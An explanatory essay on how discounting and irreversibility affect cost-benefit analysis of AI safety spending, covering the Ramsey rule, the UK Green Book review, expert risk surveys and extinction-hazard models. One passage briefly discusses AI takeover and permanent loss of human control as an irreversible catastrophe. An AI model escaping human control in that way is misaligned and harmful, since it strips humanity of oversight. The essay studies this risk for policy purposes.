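# Discounting and Irreversibility in Evaluating Spending on AI Risk Mitigation

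## What is being weighed: safety spending now against losses later

Economists evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) risk mitigation by weighing the money and output people give up today to make AI safer against the later losses this may prevent. They use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's costs and benefits and compares the totals. Governments use the same method for dams, vaccines and flood walls, but it is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the costs fall now while the benefits may be decades away, so the result depends heavily on discounting, the practice of counting a future dollar for less than a present one. Second, some of the feared losses, above all human extinction, would be permanent, unlike the recessions and floods that economists are used to pricing.

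Economists who have studied the problem disagree. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds a case for very large safety spending, while others think that slowing AI down would cause greater losses than it prevents.

### Mitigation and who pays for it

Mitigation is any spending or restraint that lowers the chance or the size of harm from AI. Much of it builds defences. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture at the University of Tasmania, lists alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (finding out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does), testing before release and monitoring. Other measures limit dangerous capabilities directly, for instance by restricting how far AI systems may design their own successors. Mitigation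 also includes spending on regulators and the staff time that companies use to comply with them.

Slower release also counts as safety spending, although no money is paid out. When the AI company Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model, a decision mentioned in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it gave up sales, and would-be customers went without the model's potential benefits. The most extreme case would be a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

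Who bears the burden depends on the safety measure. Companies pay for their own safety teams and compliance, and pass some of the cost on to customers through prices. Philanthropists and governments fund much of the outside research, often in modest amounts. For example, four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, a funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute, receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A delayed release burdens everyone who would have gained from the product.

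Reliable totals for AI safety spending are hard to find. The entries in one list of philanthropic funders, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Both sums are uncertain. More than half of the 2026 figure is a single round entry of $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. The $350 million entry for Longview Philanthropy, which advises big donors, comes from doubling half a year's giving. Some money is counted twice because one funder passes it through another, while the 2025 entry for Coefficient Giving leaves out grants it did not publish. The list also leaves out company safety teams, government institutes and compliance departments, so spending on safety in the wider sense must be higher, though nobody can say confidently by how much.

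Spending on AI itself is still far larger. The largest technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and chips in 2026, more than a hundred dollars for every philanthropic safety dollar on the list. That ratio does not prove that safety spending is too low, because adequate protection can be much cheaper than what it protects, just as a smoke alarm costs far less than a house. Whether to spend more depends on how the cost of additional mitigation compares with the losses it would prevent.

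### Expected value and present value

Suppose a government can spend $100 million today on testing the AI systems that run a national payments network. The tests would cut the chance of a $10 billion failure twenty years from now by two percentage points. The expected benefit of the tests is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability, which is 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million.

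That $200 million arrives in twenty years. Its present value is what it is worth today after discounting:

PV = F / (1 + r)^t

Here F is the future sum, t the number of years and r the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit shrinks when compared with one today. At a rate of 3 percent, the tests are worth about $111 million, more than they cost. At 5 percent, they are worth about $75 million, less than they cost, so the government should not fund them. The Australian Treasury lecture gives 3 to 5 percent as the range common in economics.

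Expected value also does not show how often the $100 million would look wasted. In ninety-eight cases out of a hundred, the tests make no difference to whether the network fails. This drawback, which insurance shares, is one reason prevention is hard to sell to voters.

### The two costs of delay

Both sides of the argument warn about delay, but one side means delaying mitigation and the other means delaying AI. Acting late on safety adds risk, for example if the tests do not exist when a model is ready or a regulator is set up only after an accident. Delaying AI means losing the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, such as medicines, cheaper goods and faster research. A regulator who holds a model back for six months of testing gives up some of these benefits to avoid some of the added risk.

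Slowing AI progress can have both large benefits and large costs. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, both optimists and pessimists, argued that faster progress raises risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes an economy in which machines do all the work and output growth could approach 20 to 30 percent a year. If such an economy were within reach, safe, and growing at 25 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave output nearly a fifth lower in every later year.

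Much mitigation work does not delay AI. Interpretability research, for example, can proceed while new models are being built, so its only cost is its budget. An evaluation that groups such work with a moratorium will overstate the cost of the research or understate the cost of the moratorium.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

An engineer might estimate the payments network's chance of failure from past failures. An AI catastrophe has no such record, so researchers ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers.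 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these surveys, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording of one of their extinction questions and the answers in the last row below.

| Outcome | By when | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 62% (median) |
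| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities, with no new mitigation | Late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues' panel | 21.5% (mean) |
| An AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | No date | 1,321 researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

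Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of a catastrophe. A bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so a rich country can recover from an event that counts as catastrophic on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. Even allowing for that, the estimates are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to an event that had to kill only 50 people. The Saeri panel gave nearly as high a chance to a single category of risk, with a far higher threshold for deaths, and at least 10 percent to each of seventeen other categories. Part of the difference may arise because the panel could also count intangible harms, such as a collapse of democracy. I don't expect that to explain all of it, and such estimates probably depend a good deal on how the question is designed.

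The expected benefit also depends on the choice of average. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a minority of respondents with very high estimates raises the mean to three times the median, so using the mean instead of the median triples the expected benefit of the same safety programme.

Critics have singled out the 2023 survey, in which only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that their framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. The survey's lead replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. This is a good answer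 to the charge that worried researchers dominated the sample. It is a weaker one to Dietterich's objection, since everyone read the same kind of question, and the *FAQ* itself treats the numbers as rough estimates.

Selection can produce much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk before the speakers began. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

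Cost-benefit analysis requires estimates of both the level of risk and how far mitigation would lower it. Few surveys cover the second, but one by Saeri and colleagues does. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number of risk categories with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10 percent fell from eighteen to five, and dangerous capabilities remained among the five.

### Losses that heal and losses that do not

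Fraud is an example of a recoverable harm. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Some victims never get their money back, but banks tighten their checks, firms rebuild, and the economy keeps functioning. An outage that shuts down a hospital system for a week is recoverable in the same sense.

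Extinction has a different structure, which the Australian Treasury lecture expresses with a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

W is the expected total of wellbeing over all future time. u(c_t) is the wellbeing from consumption c at time t, and ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a fraud wave lowers c_t for a while, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently.

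With steady income and a discount rate of 3 percent, losing a tenth of income for five years costs less than half a year's income in present value. Losing all income forever costs about 33 years' worth. The second loss is about 70 times the first, but it is still finite, and it falls to 20 years' worth at a discount rate of 5 percent. These figures count only income and exclude the value of the lives themselves.

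Permanent loss of human control over AI would also be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed nearly all of humanity's future prospects, even if people survived. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because machine capabilities would keep growing faster than human ones. Their forecast concerns systems nobody has yet built, but some specialists think the danger is close. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

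Openly releasing a model's weights is a less obvious case of irreversibility. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who downloads them can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. A developer who later discovers a dangerous ability in the model cannot recall the copies. The release is irreversible even when society can repair the resulting harm, such as a run of thefts.

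Discounting tends to weaken the case for early action, because the money for mitigation is spent now and the benefits come later. At 5 percent a year, a loss fifty years away counts for less than a tenth of its size. At that rate, though, a harm five years away is reduced by only about a fifth, and discounting shrinks the distant benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Irreversibility tends to strengthen the case, because a later government cannot repair the damage and because there is value in keeping a choice open until more is known, which economists call quasi-option value. But it can also be a reason to deploy AI sooner, since the death of a patient while a useful system waits for approval is irreversible too.

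## How discount rates are set

The tests of the payments network were worth buying at a discount rate of 3 percent but not at 5 percent, so a government needs grounds for choosing between such rates. Some economists start from wellbeing and ask how much less an extra dollar will matter to the people who receive it later. Others start from markets and look at what the same money would earn elsewhere. Official rates usually mix the two approaches. All rates in this section are real, meaning they exclude inflation.

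### The Ramsey rule

The wellbeing approach goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and his 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. Economists now write the rule named after him as:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is pure time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. To someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

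To derive the rule, suppose society gives up one dollar of consumption today and gets back 1 + r dollars a year later. How large must r be for the trade to break even? Next year's dollars count for less on two grounds. Pure time preference divides their value by 1 + ρ. Growth makes people richer by a factor of 1 + g, which divides the value of each extra dollar by (1 + g)^η. The trade therefore breaks even when

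1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η

For rates of a few percent, this nearly equals r = ρ + ηg. For example, if ρ is 0.5 percent, η is 1 and g is 2 percent, the discount rate is 2.5 percent.

If consumption instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, with η at 1.25 and ρ still at 0.5 percent, the discount rate is −0.75 percent. A dollar delivered to that poorer future is worth more than a dollar today, even to a slightly impatient society.

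Small differences in the rate matter little over a decade and enormously over a century, as the present value of $1 billion shows:

| Discount rate | $1 billion in 10 years | $1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $508 million | $1.2 million |
| 3% | $744 million | $52 million |
| 2% | $820 million | $138 million |
| 1.5% | $862 million | $226 million |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 percent to 1.5 percent raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by about 70 percent, and multiplies that of a benefit a hundred years away by nearly 200. The discount rate is therefore seldom the biggest uncertainty for a programme meant to stop an AI-assisted attack within ten years. The mean and median expert estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of three, so the choice between them has a larger effect.

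### The dispute over pure time preference

Economists can estimate growth from national accounts and η from taxes or saving behaviour, though with wide margins of error. Pure time preference is harder to settle because it is partly an ethical question. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination", although in the same paper he also worked out what follows if people discount anyway.

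The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for Ramsey's side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit accepted that people often have good reasons to give later effects less weight, since a distant benefit may never arrive and its recipients may be richer. But he held that these reasons concern probability and need, which are only roughly related to time, so an analyst should adjust for probability and income directly and not discount for time itself.

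Nicholas Stern followed this reasoning in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set ρ at 0.1 percent, only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefits. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, objected in a 2007 review of Stern's work. He used a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2. With growth of 2 percent, his discount rate was 5.5 percent, close to the return he observed on capital. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own climate model, the model's optimal carbon price rose about tenfold.

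Nordhaus's strongest argument is that a government that chooses a low-return project out of concern for its descendants leaves them poorer than if it had invested the money at a higher return, whether or not impatience is ethical. A dollar invested for a century at 5.5 percent grows to about $211, whereas a dollar in a project that returns 1.4 percent grows to about $4.

The argument for discounting at market returns assumes that someone will make the better investment and leave it alone for a hundred years, which governments rarely do. It also assumes that money can compensate future people for the harm. That is at least arguable for many climate damages, but nobody would be left to receive the money after human extinction. Stern's defenders add that market returns reflect the choices of people saving for their own lifetimes, and not those of people who haven't been born.

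Nordhaus also argued against near-zero time preference by pointing to its consequences. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently cut consumption by 0.1 percent starting in 2200. On Stern's values, people today should be willing to give up about 56 percent of a year's world consumption to remove it. Raising ρ alone to 1.5 percent cuts that sacrifice to less than half a percent. A defender of low ρ can reply that nobody today could be sure of such a harm two centuries ahead, and that this uncertainty would justify a smaller sacrifice even without impatience. This is Parfit's point again, and I think it is right, but the 56 percent figure still applies if the harm is certain and permanent.

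Partha Dasgupta, another Cambridge economist, raised a related problem about saving. In a simple economy with a 4 percent return on capital and no technical progress, Stern's values imply that people should save about 97.5 percent of their income, far more than any society does. Raising η to 2 halves the figure to about 49 percent, and technical progress lowers it further. However, the higher η also weakens Stern's position by raising his discount rate from 1.4 to 2.7 percent.

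A more democratic argument for positive ρ is that governments should respect the preferences of their citizens, who are impatient. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor observes that people generally want good experiences sooner and put off unpleasant ones. This is good evidence about how people treat their own lives, but weaker evidence about how much they would let a stranger lose in 2150 to gain something today.

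Specialists still disagree about ρ. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom describe good estimates of social preferences as scarce and keep the Treasury's existing value of 0.5 percent.

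The two sides are closer on the discount rate as a whole than on ρ. Much of the 5.5 percent return that Nordhaus observed is a reward for bearing risk. Safe returns are much lower. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-protected British government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 percent in June 2026, depending on maturity. An economist who uses market evidence to discount safe benefits will therefore choose a rate of about 2 percent, not far above Stern's rate. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how risky a project's benefits are.

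The disagreement over ρ has modest effects for AI harms within a decade. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 1.5 percent lowers the present value of a benefit ten years away by about 13 percent, compared with three quarters for a benefit a century away.

### Why an uncertain rate falls with distance

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next hundred years. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in 1998 that averaging the plausible rates gives too little weight to the distant future.

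When the future discount rate was uncertain, Weitzman averaged the present values at each possible rate rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the rate will be either 1 percent or 7 percent for the next century, with equal chances. At 1 percent, $1 billion in 100 years is worth about $370 million today, and at 7 percent about $1.2 million, so the average is about $185 million. A single rate of about 1.7 percent gives the same result. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent gives about $20 million.

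The effect grows with time. The same uncertainty is equivalent to a rate of about 3.5 percent over ten years and about 1.2 percent over 300 years. Over long periods, a high rate would make the sum almost worthless, so nearly all the expected present value comes from the chance that the rate is low.

Christian Gollier, a French economist, noticed that the reasoning seems to work equally well in reverse. If someone invests a dollar today at the same uncertain rate, after a century it grows to $2.70 or $868. The average is about $435, equivalent to annual growth of 6.3 percent. By this reasoning, a project with distant benefits would have to match that rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. In the future where money grows at 7 percent, people would probably be very rich, and an extra dollar would mean little to them. Once the calculation weights each outcome by the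 value of a dollar in it, both versions give a discount rate that falls towards the lowest possible rate.

The decline also requires lasting uncertainty. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, good and bad years would largely cancel out over a century and the long-run rate would barely fall. Freeman and Groom found in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to lower the rate much. Only uncertainty about the country's long-run growth regime, such as a possible permanent slide from 1.5 percent growth to 1 percent, lowered it substantially. They estimate that the rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, less than the fall the Treasury had been using.

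### Official rates in the United States and Britain

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on evaluating regulations. The 2003 version has them do each calculation twice, once at 3 percent to represent what savers earn on government bonds, and once at 7 percent to represent the average pre-tax return on private capital. For effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate.

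In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a default of 2 percent, based on thirty years of government bond yields, and provided for lower rates in the very long run. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and restore the 2003 guidance. The tests for the payments network cost $100 million, and their expected benefit is worth about $135 million at 2 percent. Under the restored guidance, the benefit is worth $111 million at 3 percent but only $52 million at 7 percent, so whether it exceeds the cost depends on which official rate is used.

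Britain has moved the other way. HM Treasury's manual for judging public projects is *The Green Book* (2013), which it has revised many times. Until 2003 the Treasury based its discount rate on private-sector returns, according to its background to the latest review. It then switched to the Ramsey rule and a rate of 3.5 percent, which stood until Freeman and Groom's review recommended 3 percent in June 2026.

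The Treasury has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent, which will be reviewed every five years. It announced the cut on 4 September, as Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported, and updated the Green Book on 28 October. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The headline rate and the five-yearly reviews are now policy, but the further details below are Freeman and Groom's proposals.

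The half-point cut looks like a small adjustment, but the review changed most of the numbers behind it:

| Component | Old Green Book | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth rate (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Total from the rule | 2.5% | 1.875% |
| Rate for safe benefits | 2.5% | 2% |
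| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and British growth has been slower since. Freeman and Groom regard the Ramsey rule as a useful simplification, not an exact measurement, so they compared its result with bond yields, expert opinion and foreign practice, then rounded it up to 2 percent.

The simple rule assumes steady growth. The rare-disaster adjustment accounts for the occasional economic collapse, when an extra dollar is worth much more. With η at 1.25, a dollar is worth about 2.4 times as much to a society whose consumption has halved. Even a one-in-fifty chance of this raises the expected value of a guaranteed dollar by almost 3 percent. People who understand this save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate at which they discount safe benefits.

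The addition for risk is still 1 percent, but it now represents a different kind of risk. In the old Green Book it stood for catastrophic risk, which combined existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom use it to account for how most projects' benefits rise and fall with the economy. A new road, for instance, carries the most traffic in good times, when people are richer and need the benefit less. They reject the older view that a government can ignore this kind of risk because it spreads its money across thousands of projects, since that doesn't help if they all do badly in the same recession.

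Market evidence would support a somewhat larger addition, about 1.9 percent on their central estimate, which would bring the headline rate to about 3.9 percent. That is still far below the American 7 percent. Comparisons with market rates can also mislead when they ignore inflation. In the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, Hayden Holmes contrasts the Treasury's 3 percent with a five-year government bond yield of around 5 percent, but ordinary bond yields include expected inflation and the Treasury's rate does not.

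Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to stop testing how results change under other discount rates, including the old check with ρ at zero. Ending these tests would prevent departments from choosing whichever rate suits them. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. The drawback is that a reader would see only one present value for a project lasting a century, even though lowering ρ from 0.5 percent to zero would raise the value of its most distant benefits by nearly two thirds.

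### Social insurance and AI risk mitigation

Some projects do the opposite of the road. They bring little benefit in normal times and a great deal in a disaster, as fire insurance does for a household. Freeman and Groom call these "social insurance" projects and propose to subtract half a point for risk instead of adding a full point, which gives a rate of 1.5 percent. Both schedules then fall with distance:

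| Years from now | Old Green Book | Freeman and Groom, standard projects | Freeman and Groom, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Beyond 125 | not counted | explicit welfare analysis | explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. To discount a benefit 40 years away, an official would use 3 percent for the first 30 years and 2.5 percent for the last ten. Under the two new schedules, a benefit of $1 billion a hundred years away is worth about $78 million today if discounted as a standard project and about $339 million if discounted as social insurance.

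Freeman and Groom give as examples pandemic preparedness, measures against the largest terrorist attacks, and wartime protection. Including AI risk mitigation in this category is an inference, and it holds better for some kinds of mitigation than others.

A project must guard against a severe risk to society as a whole. Screening orders of synthetic DNA so that nobody can use AI to build a dangerous virus would fit well because it is close to pandemic preparedness. Work against AI-enabled fraud would not, since those losses are steady and spread over many victims. The payments-network tests probably don't meet this condition either, because a $10 billion failure would cost well under one percent of annual output in an economy the size of Britain's, unless it set off a wider financial collapse.

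The benefits must also arrive when society is doing badly. Mitigation can meet this condition even if it prevents the bad times from ever appearing, as measures to avert terrorist attacks do. But AI may become most dangerous while it is making people rich. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the economy is also most likely to boom under rapid progress.

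Suppose AI doubles consumption per person and an AI disaster then destroys a tenth of it. People would still consume 80 percent more than today, and with η at 1.25 an extra dollar would be worth less than half what it is worth now. Preventing that disaster is not social insurance in Freeman and Groom's sense, because their argument for the low rate concerns futures in which society is much poorer than today. If the disaster instead cut consumption to a quarter of its new level, people would consume half as much as today and the argument would apply in full. The case for 1.5 percent thus depends on the size of the loss relative to the earlier gains, and analysts would have to estimate both.

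Even a project that met these conditions would need the Treasury's explicit consent, which Freeman and Groom would reserve for exceptional cases. Without it, AI safety spending would be discounted at 3 percent, the same rate as roads and hospitals. For the payments network, the lower rate would raise the value of the tests from $111 million to about $149 million. That would give a useful margin over their cost but would not dramatically change the case for them.

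Officials would probably not use either schedule to evaluate the largest AI policies. Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for non-marginal projects, meaning those big enough to change the economy around them. Officials would model people's wellbeing over time with and without the project and compare the two paths. A discount rate cannot replace this analysis because the Ramsey rule takes growth as given, and a worldwide halt to advanced AI, or a decision to speed it up, could change growth. Freeman and Groom also consider standard discounting a poor tool for irreversible outcomes "such as extinction or lock-in". They are discussing the environment, where extinction presumably means the loss of species, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to humanity.

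They require the same analysis for effects more than 125 years away, where small errors in the rate compound into large differences in value. Such distant effects can make up much of the cost of an existential catastrophe, depending on the discount rate. At a constant 3 percent, only 2.5 percent of the cost of permanently losing a steady income falls after year 125. On the social insurance schedule, with the last rate continued indefinitely, the same loss costs about 102 years' worth of income instead of 33, and more than a third of it falls after year 125.

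## How extinction risk and fast growth change the discount rate

Stern raises the discount rate slightly to account for the chance of extinction. This makes sense for a flood wall, which has no effect on that chance, but AI safety spending is meant to lower it. The risk of extinction therefore enters the evaluation twice, as a reason to discount every project with distant benefits and as the risk that the spending is meant to reduce.

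### The value of a future that may end

Suppose humanity enjoys the same welfare u every year until it dies out. The hazard rate h is the chance per year of extinction, given that it has not happened yet. If h is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). Pure time preference multiplies the weight on year t by e^(−ρt). Adding up all future years gives the value of the future:

V = ∫ u e^(−ρt) e^(−ht) dt = u / (ρ + h)

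A constant hazard has the same effect as extra impatience. With ρ at 0.5 percent, a permanent half-point cut in the hazard is worth very different amounts depending on how much danger remains:

| Change in yearly extinction risk | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.5% | 67 years of welfare | 100 years | 33 years |
| From 5% to 4.5% | 18 years | 20 years | 2 years |

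The cut in extinction risk is worth about eighteen times as much in the safer world as in the more dangerous one. In the more dangerous world, people who survive this year face almost the same risk next year, so their expected future is short.

A hazard of 5 percent a year is extreme, since it leaves less than a 1 percent chance of surviving a century. The median estimate in the survey by Grace and colleagues is 5 percent in total. Spread evenly over a century, that is a hazard of about 0.05 percent a year, which reduces the value of a benefit fifty years away by only 2.5 percent. Extinction risk on this scale therefore hardly matters for roads and hospitals. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the same benefit would lose 39 percent of its value.

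An analyst evaluating mitigation can easily count extinction risk twice. The benefit of mitigation is a higher chance of being alive in each future year, and that chance already depends on h. If the analyst also includes h in the discount rate, the gain in the first row comes out at 10 years instead of 33. The old Green Book made this mistake easy by including existential risk in its discount rate.

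### The Paradox of Doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a growing threat of extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. In its model, people are impatient only because they might die, so the discount rate depends on two risks: the yearly chance m that a given person dies of ordinary causes, and the yearly chance h that everyone dies.

Someone who cares only about her own consumption discounts the future for her risk of death, and it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. If h is the annual risk of extinction and m is her annual risk of dying from other causes, she survives the next year with probability (1 − h)(1 − m). If m is 1.25 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 80 years, and h is 0.5 percent, she discounts at about 1.75 percent a year.

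Altruism towards descendants removes m from the discount rate when births exactly replace deaths, leaving only h, or 0.5 percent. Someone who values her family's future consumption as much as her own loses nothing by waiting if her children will be there to consume in her place. Extinction risk still counts because her children would die too. The long-run rate is the same for a government that adds up everyone's welfare.

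Growiec and Prettner also consider the evolutionary perspective of a "selfish gene", which benefits from whatever spreads it. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births only partly offset deaths. The discount rate still includes part of m and all of h.

If people learn that h is 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.75 to 2.25 percent, while the altruist's doubles. The people most inclined to invest in the future therefore react most in proportional terms. Prevention costs money now and brings benefits later, so a higher discount rate makes it less attractive, and neglecting it makes extinction even more likely. Not knowing about the risk doesn't help either, because people who believe that h is zero see nothing to prevent.

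Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and lower their estimate of h at the same time. This exception is broader than it looks, because cost-benefit analysis only recommends mitigation that is expected to work. The paradox then reduces to the weaker result in the table above, that a given cut in risk is worth less when the remaining risk is higher.

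The paradox also seems too small to explain much of the neglect of extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount at about 33 percent a year on average, and economic models that use about 5 percent. Adding half a percentage point to a rate of 5 percent lowers the value of a benefit twenty years away by only 9 percent.

### A short dangerous period

Both the formula and the paradox assume that the danger never changes. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be temporary. They think humanity will either fail to control the technology or learn to manage it and become much safer. If they are right, most of the incentive to act returns.

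Suppose the danger lasts ten years, after which the hazard falls to 0.1 percent a year for good. Pure time preference is still 0.5 percent, and mitigation affects only the ten dangerous years:

| Yearly risk during the ten years | Value of the future | Gain from a half-point cut | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 153 years of welfare | 7.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 5% | 104 years | 5.1 years | 28 years |

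In the more dangerous world, the half-point cut in risk is now worth 5 years of welfare, even though it lasts only a decade. When the danger was permanent, a permanent cut of the same size was worth less than 2 years. Halving the risk is now worth nearly four times as much when the risk is 5 percent as when it is 1 percent, which fits the common-sense view that people should spend more on larger threats.

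David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the danger will pass. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he divides time into centuries and sets pure time preference at zero. If each century has the same value v and the same extinction risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth prevents more risk, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even a 10 percent cut in the risk of every century, including this one, is worth only five-ninths of v if that risk is 20 percent.

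Thorstad then lets the danger end. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and much lower afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed v. The second is the improved chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by V_safe, the value of living in it. With r at 20 percent and f at 10 percent, the results in centuries of present value are:

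| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Mitigation is thus enormously valuable only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

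Such a large and lasting fall in risk needs explaining, because people who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will presumably be more powerful still. Thorstad finds the hope that humanity will become wiser short on detail. Greater international unity, for example, might help because each country now ignores most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to others. But several countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each government cares about by twenty at most. He also doubts the argument, based on a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, that richer societies will spend enough on safety to make the risk low.

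Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for instance by helping a single authority manage all the other risks. This is a serious gap for AI policy. Well-controlled AI could bring about the lasting safety he is looking for, although an authority with that much power would also be dangerous. Each new generation of AI systems could instead bring a new risk, and the dangerous period would then last as long as developers kept improving the systems.

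His argument is also aimed at the claim that mitigation has astronomical value, but a government only needs to know whether the benefits exceed the costs. With ρ at 0.5 percent, lowering the later hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year raises the value of the safe future by less than a fifth, because impatience already limits how much the distant future counts. How long the dangerous period lasts matters much more. If the 5 percent yearly risk lasted a hundred years instead of ten, cutting it by half a percentage point during the first decade would be worth about 0.7 years of welfare instead of 5.1.

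### Fast growth and the states where it fails

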